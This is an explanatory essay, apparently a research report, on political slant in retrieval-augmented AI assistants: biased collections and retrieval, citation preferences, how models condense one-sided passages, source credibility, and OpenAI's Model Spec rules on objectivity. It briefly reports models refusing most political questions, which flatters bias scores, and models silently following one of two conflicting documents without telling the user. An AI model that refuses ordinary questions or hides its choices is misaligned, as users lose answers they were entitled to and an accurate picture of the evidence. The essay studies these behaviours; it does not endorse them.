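The gender test is also a clear, real example of search adding to a collection's slant. The collection of biographies of historical figures scored −0.491, meaning about 75% were of men. The top-ranked biographies scored −0.8, meaning about 90% were of men. On political questions, where the collection was evenly split, the retriever scored only −0.12.

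Zhao and colleagues then used the equation to choose passages. Their method, FARO, takes the 20 closest documents for each question and looks for the selection and order with the highest total closeness that keeps predicted system bias within 0.1 of zero. It does this by adjusting the closeness score of each document *i* for question *q* at each position:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{Rel}_{q,i}-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_{q,i}$$

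Rel is the original closeness, *a* is 1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one, |*Q*| is the number of questions, and *μ* sets the strength of the correction. FARO tries 81 values of *μ* and keeps the most relevant selection that meets the limit. The political results with five passages are below, where relevance is 1 for the five closest candidates and 0 for the five least close.

| Generator | System bias before | System bias after | Relevance kept |
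|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.135 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.365 | 0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |

Gemma's bias hardly changed because the equation wrongly predicted that it was already within the limit. Relevance generally fell more in the gender test, where there were fewer biographies of women to choose from. With two passages in that test, Llama's bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, but relevance fell to 0.885 of its original level, compared with 0.984 in the political test. FARO also requires each document's side to be labeled in advance. An owner with such labels could more simply reserve places for each stance after retrieval.

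The generators had to choose one of two answers, so they could not give a balanced answer to any single question, whatever their scores. A system that always gave the liberal answer on guns and the conservative one on taxes could get a perfect score of zero, but users would still see only one side of each issue. Zhao and colleagues state that an equal split is a target for their matched questions, not a general rule.

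Refusals also count as zero. Without retrieval, Gemma's political bias score was only −0.10, but the model refused 89% of the 200 questions. The score implies that 21 of its 22 answers were liberal and one was conservative. Zhao and colleagues warn that refusal is not evidence of fairness and that readers should look at the bias score and refusal rate together.

### Which outlet gets the citation

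A balanced set of passages can still lead to lopsided citations. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired left-leaning and right-leaning news articles on 1,340 events from 2024. They gave five generators a neutral question and both articles, and told them to cite exactly one. The score is the number of left citations minus right citations, as a percentage of the total, so a score of 10 means 55 left citations for every 45 right ones. They also ran the test with the outlets' names removed, and with the names swapped.

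| Generator | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 |

All five models favoured left-leaning outlets, as did the public AI search products audited in studies such as *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). In four of the five models, the preference followed the outlet's name, so a right-leaning article did better under a left-leaning outlet's name. Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet matters more than the content. GPT-4o doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it kept more than half of its preference without the names and still favoured the left-leaning text under a right-leaning name. Yet it could identify an article's leaning from the text alone only 64% of the time,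 compared with almost 100% from the outlet's name.

With outlet names shown, the six retrieval methods that Dai and colleagues tested on the same articles scored between −2.8 and 1.6, so most of the preference came from the generators, not the ranking. Instructions to be unbiased increased the preference in nearly all cases. Removing outlet names reduced it, but would also take away a useful sign of a source's reliability.

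The wording of the question affected the score more than the outlets' names did. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 6.8 to 19.4 when the question came from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −13.1 when it came from the right-leaning article. Swapping the outlets' names moved the score by only 7.5 points.

These preferences are modest and come from older models, which had to choose only one article to cite. An assistant would not normally have to make that choice, and often it would not affect the answer. In one pair, CNN Business and Fox Business reported the same US employment figures, and either article supported the same sentence. The preference matters more when the two articles disagree, or when readers follow the link to learn more.

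### When the other side is not in the collection

Reranking, retraining and rewording can only work with documents already in the collection. The library's assistant could give its visitor a better mix because three of its ten passages defended rent control. If all 4,000 of the landlords' passages oppose it, every position in the ranking has the same bias whichever passages the retriever picks. Each *E* in Zhao and colleagues' equation is then fixed at its extreme value, and reordering can't change the predicted slant of the answer. A larger cut-off would only add more of the landlords' passages, and a question about tenants would retrieve what the landlords had written about tenants.

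## How the model turns slanted passages into an answer

The model could still add the arguments for rent control that the landlords' collection leaves out, because its training data almost certainly included them. Whether it does depends on how far the passages override that training, and on which facts the model keeps when it condenses eight passages into a few paragraphs.

### The pull of training and the pull of the passages

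A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of these steps:

$$P(y\mid q,D)=\prod_{i}P_\theta(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},q,D)$$

Here *q* is the question with the owner's instructions, *D* is the set of retrieved passages, and *θ* is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Both training and the passages therefore affect every word of the answer. Training gives the model facts and arguments about rent control, a leaning on some disputes, and habits such as declining certain political questions. The passages make the claims they contain more likely to appear in the answer. If many of the retrieved briefs report that owners sell their flats, "sell"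 becomes a likely word after "owners".

A reader cannot tell from a sentence which of the two produced it. Some models write out their reasoning before answering and may mention a conflict there, but they generate that reasoning in the same way, and users often don't see it.

On matters of fact, a model's answers tend to follow the retrieved passages over what it learned in training. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models were highly receptive to outside evidence, especially evidence that agreed with their training. The usual instruction to answer only from the passages strengthens this tendency. Consistent with this pattern, Kim and colleagues' largest model lost nearly all of its own political leaning once it had a document to answer from.

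### How far arguments move a model's stance

Triedman and Shmatikov tested the two influences against each other on 107 contested American issues. They took the issues, along with 517 arguments for and 498 against, from ProCon, a debate site run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. For each issue they wrote six neutrally worded prompts that required the model to choose position A or position B, and they reversed the order of the positions in half of them. The prompts contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. There was no retriever, so the test isolates how the generator uses the arguments in its prompt.

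Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered every prompt 15 times, for a total of 105,930 answers per model. To save money, Triedman and Shmatikov ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini only on ten issues where the other five models disagreed strongly.

When given no arguments, the models often strongly favored one side. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the answers took the same side. All five models that answered the full set were this consistent on 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport. On other issues, the answer depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B favored keeping the US penny in circulation every time, while Claude Opus 4 did so in 1.1% of its answers. An owner who chooses a generator therefore also chooses its leanings, probably without knowing what they are.

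Adding arguments generally moved the answers towards the side with more arguments. The effect was clear in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues.

| Arguments in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% for removal, 50% against |
| Only for removal | 100% for |
| Three for, one against | 93.3% for |
| Three against, one for | 59.4% against |
| Only against removal | 97.2% against |

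A single opposing argument can change a model's answers substantially. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, all of its answers opposed the law. Adding one argument in favour reduced that to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points. The library's sixth-ranked passage, which missed the cut-off by 0.02, could therefore have affected the answer well out of proportion to its one-in-six share of the text.

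To compare models, Triedman and Shmatikov gave each an "open-mindedness" score on each issue:

$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{9}\sum_{c}w_c\,\lvert p_c-p_0\rvert\,\mathbb{1}[\text{majority stance changes}]$$

In the worked example, *p*₀ is the share of answers in favour when the model is given no arguments, and *p*ᶜ is the share when it is given arguments in setting *c*. The weight *w* is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced set. A setting adds nothing unless the model's most common answer switches sides.

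Average scores ran from 5.2 to 7.1 on the full set and from 5.7 to 10.6 on the ten most disputed issues, where Grok 3 scored highest, 39% above the median. The scale makes these scores look low for models that the study calls open-minded. To score 100, a model would have to abandon its position even after seeing only arguments in its favour. A model that started entirely on one side, followed every lopsided set of arguments and kept its position when the arguments were even would score 33. The scores are useful for ranking models but are a poor measure of how easily any of them changes position.

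Every model tested on the full set of issues had some on which one-sided arguments did not change its answers. Similarly firm positions may partly explain why Truth Search AI contradicted the president while drawing on conservative sources. Occasionally the answers moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. Given only arguments against banning TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B supported a ban 12.2 percentage points more often than before. Such reversals occurred on three issues for that model, four for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with average shifts between 1.1 and 6.1 points.

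Claude Opus 4 had 26 reversals, but mostly because it had refused to answer when the prompt contained no arguments. In that condition, it declined to take a position in 83.3% of its answers on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism and 74.4% on reparations for slavery, and it refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments, even an equal number for each side. A refusal counts for neither side, so support for both sides can rise when the refusals stop.

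That result matters to an owner who chooses a cautious model hoping it will stay out of political disputes, because the model may drop its caution after reading a single retrieved passage. However, the prompts required a choice between two positions, which users seldom ask an assistant to make. Opus 4 might have described both sides if it had been given the same arguments with an open question about gun control. The nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

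### What the model keeps when it condenses

Suppose the library's assistant receives eight 300-word passages on rent control, six critical and two not, and writes a 120-word answer. The answer has room for a twentieth of the text. The model might open with the industry report's estimate of lost supply and give the tenants who kept their homes half a sentence. It might merge the report's summary, press release and conclusion into "several sources find", which counts one source as three. It might also mention the study of construction under a law that exempts new homes but leave out the exemption, which is the most likely reason the study found little harm. A passage would support most of these sentences, but the answer as a whole would be more critical than the passages.

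A model can also leave a disagreement out of its answer entirely. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examines cases where two documents give incompatible answers to the same factual question. The user sees the answer the model chose but isn't told that the documents conflicted or which one the model followed.

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoliFrameQA, a benchmark for measuring this kind of selection. It has 1,907 questions about US political news, each with three short articles on the same event from outlets that the media-ratings site AllSides classes as left, centre and right. "Centre" describes an outlet's position relative to others and does not mean neutral. A model checked that each article alone contained enough to answer the question, so if an answer relies on one article, the cause is selection rather than a lack of facts in the others.

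GPT-4o mini wrote a reference answer from each article separately, and another model split these into about 71,400 single facts. About 47,000 also appeared in another side's answer. Of the rest, Lai and colleagues' software labelled about 19,200 neutral and 5,200 biased. A biased fact can be entirely true, but including it when the other sides do not could sway a reader's view of the event. In a sample about a special congressional election in North Carolina, one article reported that allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had cancelled an earlier candidate's victory. The combined answer reduced this to "controversies related to election fraud" and gave more room to President Trump's rally for the eventual winner.

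Let *A* be the facts in the combined answer, *N* the shared and neutral facts available from the three articles, *B* all the biased facts, and *B*ᵏ those from side *k*. The benchmark then uses three measures:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|N\cap A|}{|N|}\qquad\text{BiasRatio}=\frac{|B\cap A|}{|A|}\qquad\text{SBias}^k=\frac{|B^k\cap A|}{|B^k|}$$

Coverage is the share of the useful facts that appear in the answer. BiasRatio is the share of the answer's facts that are biased. SBias is the share of one side's biased facts that appear in the answer. Suppose the articles contain 20 useful facts and three biased ones, one from the left and two from the right. The answer has 12 facts: ten useful ones, the left's biased fact and one of the right's. Its Coverage is 50%, its BiasRatio is 17%, and its SBias is 100% for the left and 50% for the right.

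All the models passed on biased facts. The results for the four that Lai and colleagues ranked are below.

| Generator | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

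No model did best on both Coverage and BiasRatio. GPT-4o mini, which was excluded from the ranking because it had written the reference answers, had the highest Coverage (58.7%) but also the highest BiasRatio (11.3%). Llama 2 had the lowest Coverage and the lowest BiasRatio. Its answers contained fewer biased facts for their length, but they still included more than half of each side's biased facts, so the model does not seem to have filtered them out.

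Llama 2 kept biased facts at a higher rate than useful ones. The other three models kept both kinds at similar rates, which is a milder problem than the "selective amplification" in the study's subtitle. The evidence that models favour one side's biased facts is weak. All four kept a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, but the gaps were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Llama 2's ran from −1.3 to 7.5. The articles for an average question contain fewer than three biased facts in total, so a single fact can change a score a great deal. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the gap changed sign between runs for two of the three models they tried.

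BiasRatio is also uncertain because it depends on judgements about slant. Five people judged each of 594 facts, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software that labelled the rest agreed with the majority about as well. Both levels of agreement are normal for media bias, where people often disagree about what is slanted.

### Why attempts to remove the bias shortened the answers

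Lai and colleagues tried four remedies on 500 of the questions. Two changed only the prompt. One prompt explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, while the other briefly asked for neutrality. The other two remedies retrained the model on pairs of answers, one of which passed on more biased facts than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly to produce answers like the less biased one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here with automatically graded pairs, first trains a second model to score answers and then trains the original model to produce answers that score well.

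| Remedy | Llama 2 Coverage | Llama 2 BiasRatio | Qwen2 Coverage | Qwen2 BiasRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Explanation of the three sides | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Every remedy lowered BiasRatio but also lost useful facts, and DPO had the largest effect on both. Its training pairs rewarded answers that included fewer biased facts but did not reward keeping the others, and the easiest way to include fewer biased facts is to include fewer facts overall. Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies worked largely by reducing the amount of information in the answers.

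Shortening cannot be the whole explanation, though. With DPO, SBias rose for all three sides in both models, but BiasRatio fell by about two-thirds or more. Losing useful facts while keeping biased ones should have raised BiasRatio. The averages may combine very uneven answers, some nearly empty and others little changed. Whatever the cause, none of the remedies reduced bias without lowering Coverage.

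Newer and larger models did no better overall. BiasRatio rose from 7.9% for Llama 2 7B to 11.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 10.0% for both Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B. It was almost the same for Llama 3.1 70B as for the 8B version. Qwen2.5 72B had a lower BiasRatio than Qwen2.5 7B (9.0% against 11.5%), but it passed on more of each side's biased facts.

The six newer models also covered only 35% to 39% of the useful facts, partly because several wrote shorter answers. Like Llama 2, they all kept biased facts at a higher rate, passing on at least 41% of each side's biased facts and in most cases more than half. Perhaps models that summarise heavily are more likely to keep striking details than routine ones. None of the six has more than 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind leading commercial assistants.

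PoliFrameQA always supplies an article from each side, so it measures how a model condenses a debate when every side is represented. It does not test what happens when a perspective is missing, as in the landlords' collection.

### When every passage comes from one side

In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) did restrict the retriever to a single side. They started with about 1,100 scientific articles on COVID-19 published between 2020 and 2022. Just over a tenth promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed official standards. They statistically analyzed which words occurred together, identified three contrasts between the two groups, and kept the five most extreme articles at each end of each contrast, 30 in all. For each question, the retriever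 could search only the articles at one end.

They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature *T*, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P_T(y_i)\propto P(y_i)^{1/T}$$

The study used five temperatures from 0.1, at which the model almost always writes its most probable token, to 0.9, at which it chooses nearly in proportion to the original probabilities. It measured how closely the answers resembled the articles at the chosen end, using word frequencies, embeddings and both together.

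The model's answers resembled the retrieved articles more when it was given them than when it wasn't. When one prompt told the model to use only the articles, the resemblance grew with temperature and was greatest at 0.9. When a second prompt described the articles' ideology and told the model to reflect it, the resemblance peaked at 0.5. The abstract's finding that slant carries over most at moderate temperatures therefore fits only the second prompt. The choice of prompt had a much larger effect than temperature (effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.70, against 0.16 to 0.24). Telling the model to stay neutral reduced the resemblance, at least for GPT-4o mini.

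An owner can conclude that adjusting the temperature will not do much about a slanted collection. The study is less informative about whether the answers took the articles' side, because it measured resemblance and not stance. An answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine shares much of its vocabulary with a paper that recommends it. Without retrieved articles, models told to adopt the ideology produced answers that resembled its texts less than the answers of models given no such instruction, which suggests that resemblance does not track ideology well. Salari and colleagues say that human evaluation may be needed.

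### Whether models discount an interested source

A careful reader gives less weight to a landlords' association on rent control than to a disinterested researcher, often with good reason. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026) found that people consider a scientific study less credible once they learn it was privately funded. If the generator also took a source's interests into account, it could warn the visitor or at least soften its claims.

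In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with two web passages that supported opposite answers, and counted how often the models sided with each. Every model except GPT-4 sided more often with passages that closely matched the question. Adding a line that stated which question the text was about made models substantially more likely to side with a passage. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference or lowered that likelihood.

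The passage against a link between aspartame and cancer quoted the International Sweeteners Association and a beverage industry body, so the material included some sources with a commercial interest. But Wan and colleagues did not vary who was speaking, and they left out web addresses and publication dates. Their experiment shows that a passage's relevance strongly affected the models' answers, but not whether a declared interest would have made the models rely on a passage less. The models they tested are also several generations old.

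More recent work does vary the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They attributed the facts to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media accounts, and measured how much each attribution changed the probability of a model's answer. Government agencies generally ranked first, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

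Repetition reversed that order. When the prompt contained the same social media post twice, every model favoured it over the government agency, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two accounts above a single copy produced a shift of only 6 points, so the effect came mostly from the repeated text, not the number of people behind it. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. In the library's assistant, three near-identical passages from one industry report can take up places in the search results and may also lead the generator to give the report's claim more weight.

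Schuster and colleagues tested types of source, though, and not what a source had to gain. A trade association's report might look as institutional to a model as a government agency's. The closest test of interest itself is by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*. They compared models' judgements with a formula from psychology in which a speaker gives advice according to a mix of the listener's benefit *R*ᴸ and the speaker's own *R*ˢ:

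$$R_{\text{joint}}=\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

The weight *λ* is 1 for a purely generous speaker and 0 for a purely selfish one. A listener should put little faith in a recommendation from a stranger they know will earn a large commission, and more in the same recommendation from a close friend with nothing to gain.

Wu and colleagues gave models short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine, and asked them to rate how trustworthy each speaker was, how attractive the payment was and how good the recommended option was. They then calculated what the third rating should be, given the model's first two. For four of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation between the actual and calculated ratings was between 0.79 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Three models trained to reason at length did worse, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.72.

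The discount nearly disappeared in realistic text. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three of the models for the same kinds of rating. The correlations fell below 0.2, and several were close to zero. The models' ratings of a product therefore hardly depended on their ratings of the channel's trustworthiness or of what it gained, though this does not mean that they accepted the advertisements' claims. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but to no more than 0.31. Even with that instruction, the ratings generally fitted the formula better for short transcripts than for long ones.

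Retrieved passages are probably closer to the transcripts than to the scenarios, since they are long and rarely spell out what the author stands to gain. We found no test of declared interests in retrieved documents, though one may exist. A more basic problem for a landlords' assistant is that the model may have no sign of who wrote the passages. Software that splits a brief into passages can separate the argument from the title page with the association's name on it, and the name is then lost unless the software attaches it to every passage. Even a model that recognised the association's interest could do little more than make its answer more tentative if it had to answer only from the passages.

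## When a balanced answer is owed, and who may set that aside

The landlords' association doesn't necessarily wrong a visitor when its assistant gives a one-sided answer about rent control. Lawyers and campaigners routinely give one-sided answers, and most people know that they do. Whether the association owes the visitor a balanced answer depends on what kind of question the visitor asked and who has the authority to decide how the assistant answers it.

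### Which questions call for balance

The simplest test of whether a question is contested is whether people disagree about it in public. Anyone can apply this test by reading a newspaper, and the owner of the collection has no say in the result. But a question passes once enough people dispute the answer, whatever their reasons, so whether vaccines cause autism would qualify. An interested party could also make a question contested by paying for enough public dispute, much as the tobacco industry prolonged doubts about the harms of smoking.

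In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Hand defends a stricter test, the "epistemic criterion", which goes back to the philosopher Robert Dearden. A question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without any of those views being contrary to reason. Hand writes about schools and starts from the aim of teaching pupils to think rationally. A teacher who presents a settled question as open, or an open question as settled, misleads pupils about how strong the evidence is. How to teach a question therefore depends on the evidence and arguments, not on how many people take each side.

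The argument also applies well to someone who asks an assistant a question to find out what to believe. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge which views are contrary to reason. An association convinced that the case against rent control is overwhelming could sincerely apply Hand's test and conclude that it has no duty to present the other side. A partial remedy is to treat disagreement among people who have studied a question as evidence that the question is open, but not as the definition of an open question. The association would then have to consider what outside researchers think, and its own certainty would count for little.

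A single topic can raise both kinds of question. In a 2012 poll of prominent economists by the University of Chicago's IGM Forum, 2% agreed and 81% disagreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. A fair answer on that narrow claim leans heavily towards the landlords. But people who accept all the economists' findings can still disagree about whether a city should limit rents, because they can differ on how much a tenant's security is worth. The association's visitor asked only about supply, but may well leave thinking that the policy question is settled too.

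Shared values settle some moral questions, as evidence settles factual ones. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes these from open moral questions in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. A model should generally set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives on euthanasia without taking a stance, but it should plainly call slavery or genocide wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise reserves balance for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Both companies' positions are closer to Hand's than to the newspaper test.

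### Equal weight and due weight

An assistant can easily make the mistake of giving each side of a contested question half the answer. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of the articles they analysed, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% mainly cast doubt on it. By following a professional norm of quoting both sides, the reporters exaggerated how divided climate scientists were.

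The 53% combines years that should be judged differently. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, still thought natural variability could be large enough to explain the warming observed so far. By 2001 it attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to greenhouse gases. An article that split its space evenly was therefore much less misleading in 1990 than in 2002. An assistant can become misleading in the same way if its owner loads a fair selection of documents once and never updates it, because the weight each position merits changes as evidence comes in.

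False balance can make readers slower to reach the truth even when every report is accurate, as Weatherall and colleagues found in a model that included an even-handed journalist.

Wikipedia's rule of due weight is probably the best-known alternative. Editors must represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, not its support among the public or Wikipedia's editors. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't cover modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article. Similarly, OpenAI says its models should make the strongest case for each position on topics with several perspectives, and give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

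The most widely accepted position may not have the strongest evidence, and OpenAI's rule doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence matters more, or whose acceptance counts. Dividing space in strict proportion to acceptance can also leave a minority view too little room. If a 120-word answer were divided according to the economists' votes of 81% and 2%, the minority would get about three words, too few to state its view, let alone its strongest argument. It is better to give each serious position enough room to be understood and then tell the reader how much support it has. In the rent control example, one sentence could explain why laws that exempt new buildings might do little harm to construction, and another could add that most economists still expect some loss of rental housing.

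Due weight also has to be measured against sources outside the collection. Wikipedia's rule works because its editors can draw on any reliable source. An assistant that applied the rule only to the documents its owner supplied would treat the mix of views in them as proportionate. With the landlords' 200 papers, for example, it would give the whole answer to the landlords' view.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

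*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) argues that no assistant can fully meet such a standard. The philosophical part of the argument is that an assistant has to take some position on every political topic, and that doing nothing can also favour a side. Even choosing between "rent stabilisation" and "price controls" tilts an answer, as does deciding which positions are serious enough to include. The technical part is that the texts a model learns from, and the human ratings developers use to refine it, carry political leanings, often accidental and sometimes deliberate.

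One reply to the impossibility argument is that a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it perfectly. Fisher and colleagues accept this, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose several ways of approximating it. Adding tenants' research to a collection of 4,000 passages from landlords would leave it biased, but less so than before, so the owner can't justify leaving that research out by pointing out that every source is biased.

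Another reply is that an assistant can treat both sides neutrally even though its effects can't be neutral. Almost any true statement about rent control will help one side more than the other, but the assistant can still apply the same standards to both, for example by requiring evidence of the same quality from landlords' and tenants' groups. However, the standards themselves aren't wholly neutral. A rule that admits only statistical studies will include plenty of research on housing supply but very little testimony from evicted tenants.

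Fisher and colleagues also argue that political neutrality is often impossible to evaluate. This is a problem for their own proposal, because if nobody can measure neutrality, it is hard to know whether an approximation has come any closer. The best reply is probably that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. People who would never agree on the ideal account of rent control can agree that an answer is more balanced if it mentions the exemption for new buildings than if it leaves it out. Such comparisons are enough to find fault with the landlords' assistant, but they can't certify any assistant as neutral.

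### What OpenAI's rules allow an owner to do

Developers of language models have to decide who may set balance aside, because the organisations that build products on their models want different things from them. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, in what it calls the chain of command, and the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sets out these levels of authority, and the right-hand column applies them to the landlords' website, assuming that it runs on an OpenAI model.

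| Level | Source of the instruction | On the landlords' website |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | The ban on help with building weapons |
| System | OpenAI's rules that can vary by product or type of user | Any settings OpenAI adds |
| Developer | The customer that builds on the model | The association's instructions |
| User | The person asking, plus defaults such as objectivity | The visitor's question |
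| Guideline | Weaker defaults, such as those on style | Tone and format |
| No authority | Search results, attached files and quoted text | The eight retrieved passages |

Objectivity is a default at the user level, so the association and the visitor can both override it, but only explicitly. Guidelines, by contrast, can be overridden implicitly, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate also lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as anchors for trust that should not change unless someone asks. An explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible".

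The person reading an answer may not be able to tell that a developer has set balance aside. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user who can't see that instruction asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves a response that plainly says no and gives an argument. It marks an offer to present varying perspectives as a violation, because the model would be disobeying the developer. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and adds that its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

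Developers outrank users, so a visitor who asks for both sides won't necessarily get them. If the association has told the model to argue only against rent control, that instruction has more authority than the visitor's request. OpenAI defends this much latitude partly by arguing that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. The argument works for restrictions that annoy people, such as a shopping assistant's refusal to discuss a rival's prices. It works much less well for omissions, because users who don't notice that something is missing have no reason to go elsewhere.

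OpenAI has stricter rules for its own consumer products. It promises never to use system messages, the instructions it adds behind the scenes, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, a promise it restated in March 2026. The October 2025 Spec also requires the model to stop outside customisation from introducing biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, particularly in ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers who use its programming interface to follow these principles but doesn't require it. The landlords could therefore face different rules depending on where they put the same 200 papers. A customised version of ChatGPT should resist their slant, but an assistant on their own website could take their side if they explicitly told it to.

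On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency (announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The list of principles with the promise about consumer products is unchanged, the chain of command is fundamentally the same, and users must still be explicit to override user-level principles. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviours, so the details of the objectivity rule may differ from the 2025 wording.

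These rules describe what OpenAI wants its models to do, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully comply. The rules also don't apply to other companies. Truth Search AI, for example, uses Perplexity's technology, and America.gov runs on models from Google and xAI.

### Whether a one-sided collection is an instruction

Suppose the association loads its own papers but never tells the model to oppose rent control. If loading them counts as an explicit instruction to take a side, the model may drop its objectivity. Otherwise, the default still applies. The answers below are an interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI might give different ones.

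| What the association does | Is it an explicit instruction to take a side? |
|---|---|
| Loads only its own papers | No |
| Tells the model to answer only from the retrieved passages | No. It restricts the sources but not the stance |
| Tells the model that it is the association's assistant | Probably not. It shows who is speaking, and at most hints at a stance |
| Tells the model to explain the association's position | Yes, but only to present that position as the association's |
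| Tells the model to argue against rent control | Yes |

The answer in the first row is no mainly because retrieved passages have no authority of their own. A passage that calls rent control a failed policy is information about what landlords think, not an instruction to agree. The choice of documents may imply what the association would like visitors to believe, but an implication is not enough to override a user-level default.

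The first of two serious objections comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which record a change in October 2025 that lets models sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The Spec's example is a coding assistant that follows the instructions in a project's README file, where programmers conventionally leave them. However, most visitors who ask whether rent control reduces supply presumably want to know the answer and have not asked for a landlords' view of it, so treating a research brief as orders wouldn't fit their intention.

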